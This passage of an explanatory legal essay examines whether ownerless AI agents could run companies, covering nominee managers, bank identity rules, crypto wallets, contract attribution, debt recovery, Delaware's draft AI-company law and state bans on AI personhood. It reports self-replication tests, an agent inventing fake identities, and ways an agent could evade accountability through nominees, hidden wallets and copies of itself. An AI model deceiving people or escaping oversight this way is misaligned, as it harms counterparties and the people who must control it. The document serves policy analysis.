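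Meow's *Why Every AI Agent Should Have Its Own LLC* recommends that customers give each agent its own company, so that one agent's bad decision doesn't endanger the money that other agents manage. The agent is less independent than this suggests, because the operator's parent company owns the LLC. The bank rule covers indirect ownership, so a bank would have to identify any human being who owns a quarter or more of the LLC through the parent. The title of Meow's launch announcement, *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company*, correctly describes the company as the customer's.

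Meow's agents do clerical work for people whose identities Meow has verified. Manfred very probably did the same, with more freedom and publicity, but the public record doesn't show whose name was on the form.

### Tests of what AI agents can do

AI agents were much worse at this kind of work not long ago. In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, published *RepliBench*, 86 tasks in 20 groups covering the skills an AI system would need to copy itself and keep running without help, such as obtaining money and computing power. The strongest of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups, and in nine groups on the hardest versions of the tasks. The models struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running reliably.

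The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5 per cent in 2023 to about 60 per cent in 2025. These were simplified tasks in controlled settings, and the institute thought that models were still unlikely to complete the whole sequence undetected in the real world. Today's models are considerably stronger, so both sets of results are out of date. Meow now sells, as a routine service, some of the paperwork that would once have been a reasonable test of a model's abilities.

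In a July 2026 incident involving the institute, outside this sort of exercise, an agent invented online identities, and a human maintainer of a software project rejected its code. Inventing a website profile is much easier than opening a bank account, because most websites don't ask for an official document or the name of whoever controls a company. Still, this is a real case of an AI agent posing as people who did not exist, and of a person blocking what it was trying to do.

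Even a very capable model has no Social Security number and is not an "individual" under FinCEN's rule. More capable models may well make fraud a bigger problem for banks, but a bank can close an account if it discovers the deception, so an agent that relied on a false identity could not count on keeping its money there.

### Cryptocurrency instead of a bank

A cryptocurrency wallet doesn't require anyone to name a human being. Whoever holds its key can spend what is in it, and software can hold a key. Bayern's self-managing vending machines relied on bitcoin for this reason. A newer option is a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency whose issuer tries to keep its value fixed, usually at one dollar. It suits a business with bills to pay better than bitcoin does, because it is less likely to lose much of its value before they are due.

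Several companies now build wallets for AI agents. Coinbase released one in February 2026, according to Rentier Digital, specifically to keep agents outside the banking system. The Miami Herald's article cites nearly 500,000 active AI wallets on x402, a payment system for agents, and more than $600 million in total payments by early 2026, or about $1,200 a wallet. The figures don't show how many of these agents work for nobody, but almost all of the wallets probably have a person behind them. Fortune (2026) illustrates the typical use with an imagined journalist who tells an agent to make a chart and gives it $10 in the stablecoin USDC to buy the data.

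A company with only a stablecoin wallet can pay only those who accept stablecoins. Plover Lane would struggle, because its tenant probably expects to pay the rent from a bank account, and the plumber, the insurer and the IRS want dollars. An employer that pays wages in stablecoins still has to send payroll taxes to the government. The company could exchange its stablecoins for dollars, but the businesses that do this generally have to identify their customers, so it would again face the identity checks it avoided by using a wallet.

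Wallets carry their own risks. Rentier Digital mentions an attack in April 2026 that took $500,000 from a cryptocurrency wallet by compromising the software between an AI agent and the payment system. A bank can sometimes recover a mistaken or fraudulent transfer, but nobody can simply reverse a completed payment on a public blockchain. Deposit insurance doesn't cover stablecoins in a wallet. The issuers of the largest stablecoins can also freeze coins at a particular address, so an agent that used a wallet instead of a bank could still lose access to its money if the issuer chose to freeze it or a court ordered the issuer to do so.

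An agent that wanted only data, web addresses and computing power would have much less trouble than Plover Lane, because some sellers of these things already take cryptocurrency and many deal with customers entirely through software. It could perhaps go without a bank account as long as its suppliers didn't ask who was paying. It would also have little use for a company, at least until it needed a court to recognise its ownership of something or a supplier wanted a contract with a legal person.

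## Would contracts made by a company run by an AI agent be binding?

A company is a legal person whatever makes its decisions, so a supplier that insists on contracting with a legal person can deal with a company run by an AI agent. If an agent runs Plover Lane LLC and rents servers in its name, the contract is between Plover Lane and the supplier, and the agent isn't a party to it. Plover Lane owes the rent and can sue if the servers don't work.

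A contract made by a company run by an AI agent would normally bind the company. The harder questions are how a program's act becomes the company's act and what a supplier can recover if the company stops paying.

### Actual and apparent authority

A company usually makes contracts through people with authority to act for it. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) summarises the American rules. Actual authority covers what the company told someone to do and whatever that person reasonably understands to be necessary to do it. Suppose Plover Lane lets Karim, its manager, spend up to $100 on a courier. If he chooses a $95 service over a $75 one because it is more reliable, he is probably within his authority. If he spends $150, he may have to pay the extra $50 himself.

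Apparent authority protects outsiders, who can't see the company's private instructions. It depends on what the company led them to believe. If Plover Lane presents Karim as its manager, a hosting firm can generally hold the company to a contract he signs, even if a private document forbids him to rent servers.

Although a program can't legally be an agent, *The Bot Gave Away the Store* applies the doctrine of apparent authority to customer service chatbots by looking at what the business led customers to think the chatbot could do. A court might find the analogy useful, but American legislatures have already enacted a more direct rule.

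### Contracts that no human has seen

Under section 14 of the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person. The term covers any program that someone uses to start or answer a transaction without an individual's review, including an online bookshop's checkout and a modern AI agent. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York has adopted the act, and New York has its own law on electronic signatures. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that AI agents can probably bind the people they shop for.

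One objection is that nobody intended the contract. The drafters answered in their official comments that the intention comes from programming and using the machine. They regarded an electronic agent as a tool, and its user as responsible for the results. They also foresaw that programs might one day learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions, and left courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent if that happened.

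The federal E-SIGN Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* (2011), similarly bars courts from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it. The Act explicitly limits this rule to cases where the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

Both laws are therefore written for programs that a person uses. Plover Lane itself can be that person under the 1999 model law, which counts an LLC as a person. If Elena, the founder, had the company adopt an operating agreement that put the program in charge, the program is the company's tool. It remains so after she withdraws, as long as the company can survive without members.

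The supplier's position is weaker if nobody put the AI agent in charge. Suppose Elena dies, and an agent she had asked only to collect the rent starts renting servers. Her executor might argue that Plover Lane never authorised this. The supplier could reply that the orders came from the company's usual account and that the company had paid earlier bills. Even if a court found no contract, it might make Plover Lane pay a reasonable price for the servers it had used.

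If the AI agent had no company, there might be nobody for its contracts to bind. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) uses the term "orphan AI agent" for one whose deployer has died, dissolved, become anonymous or never existed as a legal person. The United Nations' 2024 model law on automated contracting attributes a system's actions to the persons who use it, so it doesn't obviously help with an orphan agent. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU Commission seeks to address legal uncertainty of AI-driven automated contracts* that the European Commission was considering whether to build on that model law or issue voluntary contract terms.

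The American rules give a company little protection from its own AI agent's mistakes. Under section 10 of the 1999 model law, a human who makes an error while dealing with a program can cancel the order only if the program gave them no chance to correct the error, and they report it promptly and return what they received. A company whose AI agent orders 1,000 servers instead of 100 has no equivalent right. It must rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which rarely helps someone whose error the other side had no reason to notice.

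### Whose knowledge counts?

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) is a leading decision on contracts that software made without human involvement. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 used software to trade on it. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update one of its programs. The program could then no longer collect prices from other exchanges, and orders on Quoine's exchange gradually ran out.

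Six days later, B2C2's software sold about 309 ether to two other customers for roughly 10 bitcoin each, about 250 times the market rate. The buyers had borrowed to trade, and the exchange's software placed their orders automatically when it calculated that they might not be able to repay. Quoine cancelled the 13 trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

The court held that the trades were binding contracts although nobody had known about them in advance. Quoine argued that they were invalid because the buyers had made a mistake about the price and B2C2 knew it. To decide what B2C2 knew, the court looked to the programmer, a director called Maxime Boonen. He had set 10 bitcoin as a fallback price for the software to use if the market was empty.

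The majority asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would accept that price, and whether he was trying to take advantage of the mistake. They accepted the trial judge's finding that he had mainly wanted to protect B2C2 against unexpected events. They also held that the buyers were mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract.

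The two courts disagreed slightly about timing. The Singapore International Commercial Court (2019), which held the trial, considered what Boonen knew when he wrote the program. The Singapore Court of Appeal also considered what he knew up to the moment of the trade. Otherwise, a programmer could discover a mistake, leave the software running to profit from it, and rely on having known nothing about it when he wrote the program.

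B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output. The trial judge compared such programs to a kitchen blender, and said the law would need to develop for a computer with "a mind of its own". The reasoning about Boonen is hard to apply to an ownerless AI agent, because the agent's developer may never have heard of Plover Lane and no person is running the agent.

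A contract can form without anyone's knowledge, as the trades in Singapore did. But a supplier might then be unable to prove that Plover Lane knew about a mistake or never meant to pay. A court might treat the information in the agent's records as the company's knowledge. The trial judge in the Singapore case quoted Lord Briggs, a British judge, who expected courts to identify the "governing mind" of robots as they already do for corporations.

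### An unpaid server bill

Suppose Plover Lane's ownerless AI agent rents servers for $4,000 a month, pays for a year and then stops. Three months later, the company owes $12,000. Karim is still its manager on paper, and Elena has withdrawn.

The hosting firm's simplest remedy is to switch off the servers, and most firms would do this well before three months had passed. The firm needs no court order and doesn't have to know who controls the customer. If the AI agent runs on those servers and has no copy elsewhere, it stops working too.

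Many online sellers also avoid giving credit. As Riedl and Desai point out, these sellers ask for a card or an account at a financial institution, which either declines the payment or takes on some of the risk. A card issuer that accepts the payment may therefore end up with the unpaid debt.

To recover the $12,000, the hosting firm would first sue Plover Lane and deliver the claim to Jo, its registered agent. A company generally needs a lawyer to appear in an American court, so if the AI agent doesn't hire one, the hosting firm will probably win by default. If Plover Lane still owns its flat, the firm can register the judgment against the property and, if necessary, force a sale. It can also ask the court to order the company's bank to hand over money from its account. If the company has assets like these, the hosting firm can collect without learning that an AI agent was in charge.

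The claim is much harder to enforce if the company has only a cryptocurrency wallet. The money most likely belongs to Plover Lane, but a court can't move it without the key. The court can order Karim to disclose the company's assets and punish him if he refuses, but he may not have the key either. It can also appoint a receiver, an outsider who takes control of the company's property, but the receiver would still need the key. If the money is in a stablecoin, the issuer might freeze the coins, but bitcoin has no issuer.

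Karim, the nominee, isn't liable for Plover Lane's debts merely because he manages the LLC. Riedl and Desai describe two relevant exceptions. If Karim rented the servers without revealing that he was acting for Plover Lane, the supplier can treat him as the customer. If he exceeded his authority, he broke an implied promise that he had it, and the supplier can sue him for the loss. Neither exception applies if the contract names Plover Lane and Karim had the power to sign it.

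Karim would be more likely to be personally liable if he had told the supplier that he was signing for the AI agent itself. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, someone who makes a contract for a principal that he knows can't be a party to one normally becomes a party himself. He would also be liable for fraud if he ordered the servers knowing that the company would not pay. He owes his duties as manager to the company, so a receiver might sue him for neglecting them, but the hosting firm generally could not. Even if a nominee like Lu Zhang, the Burger King cook, were held liable, there would probably be little money to collect.

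Elena doesn't owe the $12,000 just because she founded the company. She would owe it if she had personally guaranteed the account, as suppliers sometimes require for a new company. If she made Plover Lane insolvent by taking money out before she left, a receiver could try to recover that money, though the uniform LLC act gives only two years to sue. If she designed the agent to run up bills and never pay them, the supplier could sue her for fraud. Her intentions when she set up the agent would then matter, as Boonen's did in Singapore.

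The supplier might instead argue that Elena was negligent to leave an AI agent unsupervised. Negligence normally covers only foreseeable harm. *Law at the Speed of AI* discusses the legal scholar Noam Kolt's doubts that this limit suits systems as unpredictable as AI agents. Kolt would divide liability among those who design, deploy and use an agent, according to their ability to prevent harm and pay for it.

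Fagan imagines an orphan AI that sets up its own company around medical diagnostic software. He thinks existing law would not let it do this without human managers. If the law did allow it, he argues, a court could still hold the AI's original creator strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault. This would help an injured patient more than a hosting firm with an unpaid bill, because courts are reluctant to use negligence or strict liability to collect contract debts.

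Courts sometimes make owners pay a company's debts, which lawyers call piercing the veil. The tests vary by state, but judges usually consider whether an owner mixed the company's money with their own or left the company with too little to do business, and whether limited liability would produce an injustice. In *GreenHunter Energy v Western Ecosystems Technology* (2014), the Wyoming Supreme Court allowed an unpaid consultancy to collect from the parent company of an LLC that had too little money of its own.

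Veil-piercing works best against someone who controlled the company and took its money. Elena would have been a good target when she was giving Karim orders, because some courts will pierce the veil to reach a controller who owns nothing on paper. Ruth is a weaker target if she now owns Plover Lane but has received nothing from it, although lending her name to a company with no money might count against her. If the company has no members, there is no owner who could be made to pay. If Plover Lane and Heron Lane own each other, the supplier might reach Heron Lane's assets, if it has any.

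### Late filings and dissolution

A company needs regular paperwork to stay in existence. Under the periods suggested in the uniform LLC act, a state can begin to dissolve an LLC that is six months late with its annual report or fee, or that has had no registered agent for 60 days. The state then sends a notice giving the company 60 days to correct the problem. If the first report is due a year after formation, an LLC that never files anything could last about 20 months before the state dissolves it, and longer if officials are slow.

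The company may lose its good standing earlier, and the state will then no longer certify that its filings and fees are up to date. A bank or large supplier may refuse to deal with it without that certificate. In Delaware, an LLC that hasn't paid its annual tax can't sue in the state's courts until it pays, but its contracts remain valid and others can still sue it.

Jo can cause a more immediate problem by resigning, perhaps because nobody paid her fee. Under the uniform act, her resignation takes effect after 31 days at the latest. If the company doesn't replace her, it may not hear about lawsuits. A supplier that can't deliver a claim to a registered agent can use other methods, such as serving it on a state official, and could then win by default without the AI agent knowing about the case.

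Dissolution doesn't cancel the company's debts or existing contracts, and Plover Lane could still sell the flat to pay the hosting firm while it winds up. Many states let a dissolved LLC be reinstated if it files the missing reports and pays what it owes, often within two years. The rules are harsher in Britain, where a company that Companies House strikes off ceases to exist and any property it still has passes to the Crown, though the owners or creditors can sometimes have the company restored.

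A court can also end a company if somebody asks it to. The uniform act allows a member to seek dissolution if the LLC's business is unlawful or no longer practicable, so nobody could use that provision against a company without members. Delaware partly fills this gap by letting its attorney general ask a court to cancel an LLC that abuses its powers. In Britain, a creditor with an unpaid debt of more than £750 can usually ask a court to wind up the company.

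### AI agents and human fraudsters

Losing a company would probably hurt an ownerless AI agent more than a human fraudster. The fraudster can abandon a company after a few months and buy another, as the organisers of Britain's "mini umbrella" frauds did. Even without a company, he can own a house, sign a contract and open a bank account. An AI agent that loses its only company loses its means of doing all three, and would need a human or another company to buy a replacement. The agent could reduce this risk by setting up a second company while the first was still in good standing.

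LoPucki argued that the threat of prison deters some human owners but not a program. A supplier to a company run by an AI agent therefore has to rely on the company's assets, the people who helped the agent, and its own ability to cut off service.

An AI agent could also be better than many people at keeping a company in good standing, because it can file annual reports on time and pay the registered agent automatically. These rules penalise missed filings and unpaid debts, so a company that avoided both could keep making binding contracts for years without anyone asking who was running it.

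## Should the law license or forbid companies run by AI agents?

American company law has no rule specifically for companies run by AI agents, and lawmakers are considering two opposite ones. Officials in Delaware want to license and supervise these companies. A bill in Missouri would void any appointment of an AI system as a company's manager. Both proposals assume that some person or organisation is responsible for the AI system, so neither fits an ownerless agent well.

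### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

The Delaware plan began with a resolution that Governor Matt Meyer signed in July 2025. The resolution asked the state's AI Commission to write legislation for a "sandbox", a supervised trial in which the state relaxes some of its rules for participants, according to the Delaware Office of the Governor's *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative* (2025). The draft bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is dated 2 June 2026.

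The draft would create a new kind of company, the artificial intelligence company (AIC), whose manager is an AI agent working "without routine human supervision or intervention". The manager would legally be the company's agent, a status software cannot have under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*.

An AIC must have exactly one member, which can be an individual or a Delaware corporation, LLC, limited partnership or statutory trust. The member can't be another AIC, so two AICs could not own each other as Plover Lane and Heron Lane do. During the trial, only a Delaware entity may apply, and it must become the member. The only humans an applicant must name are a point of contact for the state and a "member representative", who acts for the member.

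The member has to put in enough cash to make the company "adequately capitalized". Among other things, the company must be able to pay its debts as they fall due, hold a minimum amount of cash, and own assets worth more than its debts plus that minimum. Under the draft, the Secretary of State sets the minimum.

Before dealing with anyone, the AIC must disclose who its member is, when the trial will end, how to complain, and that Delaware does not endorse it. It may test its business only with other organisations, because the draft's definition of a counterparty excludes individuals. An AIC could therefore rent servers from a hosting firm but apparently could not let a flat to an individual.

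The Delaware draft requires the AI agent to document every action in a signed record. It also presumes that the agent and the company know anything the agent has stored or "can derive", and that the agent intended any consequences a prudent person would have foreseen. A supplier could therefore start from the agent's presumed knowledge, whereas the court in the Singapore case about cryptocurrency trades had to ask what a human programmer knew. But "can derive" is very broad, since a capable model can derive a great deal that it has had no reason to derive.

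Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) write in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* that the plan excludes banking. This means an AIC can't be a bank, but it could still have a bank account, and the draft counts money in a deposit account towards the cash an AIC must hold. To open the account, the AIC would still have to name a person in control, because Delaware can't waive the federal bank rule. A bank might accept the member representative as that person, although the draft gives the representative no part in running the business.

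### Who pays for the agent's mistakes?

The draft's principal author, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware that firms would join the trial to test an autonomous company with a liability shield. The member would not owe the AIC's debts simply by being its member, but it would be liable if it used the company for fraud or wilful lawbreaking, or if it allowed business that it knew, or should have known, was outside the company's stated purpose. The draft defines "wilful" broadly, to include people who should have known that the law prohibited that kind of conduct.

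Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, called the shield too generous, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, asks why anyone would want to protect the owners of Skynet, the AI that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films. He also reports that Ann Lipton, writing on the Business Law Prof Blog, doubts that an AIC would give its owners the protection they expect.

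The wording of the draft supports that doubt. The member must keep topping up the company's capital, and a creditor can enforce this duty. Suppose an AIC's assets must exceed its debts by more than $50,000. An AIC with $80,000 in assets and $10,000 in debts meets this requirement. If a supplier then wins a $200,000 judgment against it, it needs more than $260,000 in assets, so the member must add just over $180,000. On this reading, the member has come close to guaranteeing the company's debts. But another clause frees the member from liability for those debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". A court would have to decide which clause prevails, and a firm considering the trial could not be sure of the outcome.

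Jenkins's objection applies to much more than the AIC. Elena could put an AI agent in charge of an ordinary LLC today and still have limited liability, with no minimum capital and no duty to tell suppliers about the agent. The AIC is stricter, and its added benefits for the owner are narrow. If the company has enough capital, nobody can hold the member liable just because the company was the member's instrument, which would block one argument an unpaid supplier might otherwise use to reach an owner's money. The state could also exempt the participant from particular Delaware rules.

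### When the member disappears

An AIC dissolves as soon as it has no member, and its operating agreement can't change this. Bayern's argument for a memberless LLC would therefore fail for an AIC, because it depends on using the operating agreement to override a 90-day rule.

An individual stops being a member on death, and a company when it dissolves or goes bankrupt. A legal representative of the last member "may" then wind up the AIC, but nobody has to. The AIC can keep trading for as long as is reasonably necessary to get a good price for its assets. If no representative comes forward, the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, can appoint a receiver. Until somebody brings the matter to the court, the AI agent might carry on in breach of the law.

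The rule is also easier to avoid than it looks, because the AIC's member is itself a company during the trial. Suppose Elena owns a Delaware LLC, and that LLC is the AIC's only member. If Elena dies, the AIC still has a member, and nothing in the draft dissolves the AIC until Elena's LLC dissolves. The dispute about memberless LLCs would then apply to Elena's LLC instead of the AIC.

The same gap affects sales. A member can sell its interest only as a whole, and the sale takes effect only when a state filing names the new member. This would make an AIC much harder to sell secretly than a Wyoming LLC, which has no such rule. But a buyer could instead purchase the LLC that owns the AIC, leaving the name on the AIC's filing unchanged. The draft doesn't expressly require applicants to name their own owners, although the committee that runs the trial could ask.

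The state would have strong powers if it noticed a problem. An official can suspend a participant immediately and order its AIC dissolved if there are reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, and the participant can appeal only to the committee. Creditors can ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve an AIC that is short of capital. Applicants must swear that they are technically able to terminate the AI agent. Each test must finish within 24 months, and the whole trial within 30.

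### The politics of the draft

Nobody had introduced the bill in the legislature as of 19 November, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026). Cyndie Romer, a state representative who worked on the plan, told Spotlight Delaware that legislators won't consider it until 2027. The bill will need votes from three-fifths of the members of each house because it would impose a tax of $1,000 a year on each AIC.

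It also has an opponent in Washington. On 26 October James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Meyer asking for documents about safety assessments and the industry's involvement. According to TechSpot, he warned that his inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting what states do with AI. The governor's office said it was reviewing the letter.

John Nay, a co-author of the *Science* essay that favoured putting AI agents inside companies, runs Norm Ai, which sells AI compliance software and leads the partnership developing Delaware's framework. His co-author in *Fortune*, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, is Delaware's Secretary of State and would chair the committee. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that the public case for the plan therefore comes from the official who would run it and the founder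 of a firm helping to build it. Delaware collects more than $2 billion a year from company taxes and fees, about a third of its revenue. Patibanda-Sanchez told a meeting in June that a successful new type of company would be a "huge benefit" to the state's finances, much as LoPucki's account of competition for company fees would predict.

A financial motive doesn't make Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez's argument wrong. They argue that a ban would fail because the technology already exists. They expect the activity to move offshore and onto anonymous infrastructure that no court can reach if the United States gives companies run by AI agents no way to operate legally and accountably.

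They are probably right that a ban in one state would do little. But the people they worry about could be anonymous with an ordinary Wyoming LLC, without going offshore. An AIC has to publish its member's name, submit to audits and tell every supplier that a program is in charge. It would attract firms willing to be watched, and the state might learn a lot from them, but it gives nobody else a reason to give up an ordinary LLC.

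The public might learn less. Quinn notes that, under the draft, Delaware's freedom of information law would not cover many of the records that participants submit. The committee must publish a final report, but it can choose how much to publish before then.

### Bans on AI personhood and AI managers

Other states have moved in the opposite direction. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts 12 states where legislators have introduced bills since 2022 to deny AI legal status. Four of the bills have become law, in Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023), Utah (2024) and Tennessee (2026).

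Idaho's law, the first of these, also denies personhood to animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. The public debate was mostly about environmentalism and animal rights, and AI was almost an afterthought. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) describes a later bill in Washington State that grouped AI with weather and astronomical objects. That bill was introduced after voters in one city gave a river legal rights. An animal rights group has challenged Utah's law, and the case was still pending in June.

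Tennessee's law may be narrower than the others. AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026) reports that the law excludes AI from the definitions of "human being", "life" and "natural person". A company is none of these either but is still a legal person. AI Frontiers nevertheless describes all four laws as bans on legal personhood.

On either reading, the laws change little, because no state treated software as a person beforehand. They mainly stop judges from doing so. AI Frontiers notes that they don't settle whether something that is not a legal person can run a company. Plover Lane LLC could therefore obey all four laws while a program made its decisions, because the company would be the legal person and nobody would be claiming rights for the program.

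Missouri's *HB 1769* goes further and would void any appointment of an AI system as an officer, director or manager. It would also bar AI systems from owning or controlling property, including financial accounts and digital assets, and would attribute any such property to the person or organisation responsible for developing, deploying or operating the system. A similar bill before the Ohio General Assembly would bar AI systems from serving as officers or directors. AI Frontiers listed four states that had enacted bans by September 2026, and neither Missouri nor Ohio was among them.

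A rule like Missouri's would make Bayern's arrangement much riskier, because he needs a company's operating agreement to give the program's decisions legal effect, and a court could treat that agreement as a void appointment. This might hurt people who dealt with the company in good faith. If the program had no valid authority, the company could try to escape its contracts, and a hosting firm that had supplied servers would have to argue that the company had accepted the contract anyway. The bill's official summary does not address this problem.

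The ban would not affect Plover Lane if its papers named Karim as manager. He is human, his appointment is valid, and nothing on file shows that he takes orders from an AI agent. Missouri would also struggle to apply the ban to a Wyoming LLC, because the law of the state where a company was formed normally governs who may run it.

Other parts of the bill would be more useful against such companies. Owners would have to supervise any AI system that could affect people's welfare or property, and failing to do so might count as negligence. If an AI system caused significant harm, a court could hold a parent company or "key stakeholders" responsible for a shell company they had deliberately underfunded. An injured person could use this second rule against Elena if she had founded Plover Lane with an empty account and abandoned it. The rule would be less help against Ruth, the owner on paper,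 who might have had no say in how much money the company had.

The Regulatory Review objects that these bills are permanent although AI systems are changing quickly, and suggests that they expire after ten years unless legislators renew them. Delaware's draft already sets an expiry date 36 months after enactment. Supporters of the bans have the more practical concern that companies will blame their software for the harm it does. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood* reports that some legal experts share this concern. A rule that AI can't bear liability addresses it when a company is responsible for the software, but if nobody is, the rule doesn't help the victim find a defendant.

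### Should an AI agent be a legal person?

Some scholars would fill that gap by giving AI systems limited legal personhood. Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, argues that holding the developer or user responsible becomes a fiction once a system pursues its own goals. Companies have legal personhood without being conscious, so he thinks the law could grant an AI system a few legal capacities without deciding whether it has feelings.

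Brensing proposes something close to the Delaware draft. Each AI system would work through a company with a defined purpose, owned by a human-controlled holding company that would bear the ultimate liability. He is developing a pilot with limited companies in the European Union.

Brensing also describes several papers from 2025 that take different approaches. Leibo and colleagues, researchers at Google DeepMind, treat personhood as a bundle of obligations that the law can adjust to the situation. They discuss orphan AI agents and AI systems that have escaped their owners' control. Hadfield and Koh consider letting people sue AI agents directly, which would require the agents to have assets that a court could seize. Baeyaert would recognise AI systems only in certain high-risk fields and keep humans ultimately responsible.

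In work that AI Frontiers discusses, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that advanced AI systems should be able to own property and make contracts so that the law can hold them accountable. A fine might change the behaviour of an agent that needs money and computing power to pursue its goals, even if the agent feels nothing.

On the other side, Kolt (2025) wants rules that keep a responsible human identifiable behind every AI agent. Brensing replies that such rules can't work where no human was ever meaningfully involved. LoPucki's worry about programs that escape responsibility also applies here. AI Frontiers adds that an AI system could use property rights and control of companies to accumulate wealth and power at everyone else's expense. It concludes that today's language models probably should not be legal persons, but that it is too early to rule out legal personhood for more advanced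 agents.

Much of this disagreement depends on whether legal penalties would influence an AI agent. A fine works only if a court can find the money and the agent cares about losing it. Both conditions might fail for an agent with a hidden cryptocurrency wallet and several copies of itself. AI Frontiers suggests that companies run by AI agents could soon provide some evidence. But Delaware's trial would be a poor test, because every participant would have an owner able to switch the agent off. Good behaviour might reflect the owner's fear of liability more than the agent's response to the law.

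Of the proposals discussed here, only full property rights would let an ownerless agent buy a shelf company in its own name. An agent that intended to honor its contracts might welcome becoming a legal person that others could sue, but an agent could still use a nominee to avoid responsibility.

### Reaching an agent behind a human name

An ownerless AI agent could not qualify for Delaware's trial by itself, because the law would not recognise it as a member. An LLC that the agent already controlled could in theory apply, with somebody like Karim as its representative. The committee would probably reject an applicant that couldn't say who owned it, but only if the committee asked. The agent would have little reason to apply anyway, because an ordinary LLC doesn't face such questions.

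Rules for the businesses and people such an agent depends on would affect it more directly. If American formation agents had to identify every buyer, as British and Singaporean rules partly require, an AI agent could not buy a company by email without human help or forged documents. Delaware's draft includes a modest version of this for AICs, requiring the registered agent to have contact details for the member representative and follow state rules on verifying people's identities. The check would have to cover ordinary LLCs, and whoever was paying for them, to affect the companies an ownerless agent would actually use.

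The definition in nominee rules needs to change. Under the FATF's standard, Karim has nobody to declare if he takes instructions from software. Lawmakers could require him to disclose that arrangement too. If he lied, he would commit an offence, and prosecutors would have a person to charge. This might deter a careful professional more than somebody who sells a signature for a few dollars.

A bank or register could adapt Delaware's requirement that applicants be able to terminate the agent, by asking the person named as a company's controller whether they can switch its AI agent off. Elena could truthfully answer yes about the software that collects her rent, but Karim could not if all he knows of the agent is the address its emails come from. Asking only whether a company uses an agent would reveal very little, because many honest businesses will soon let agents do most of their work.

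Banks are the best placed to ask who controls a company, because most companies need an account and federal rules already require banks to identify one person in control. They could ask again from time to time, in case that person has died or lost control of the agent. However, FinCEN is reducing repeat checks, and it would be wasteful to question millions of ordinary businesses about a problem that is still largely hypothetical. A bank could repeat the question only for accounts where the customer has given software its own access. That would miss an agent that logged in with a dead owner's password, but a fresh identity check for unusual payments might still catch it.

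None of this affects an agent that has no company or bank account and pays for its computing in cryptocurrency. Missouri's property clause would give that money a legal owner, most likely the agent's developer, but a court would still need the key to the wallet to seize the money.
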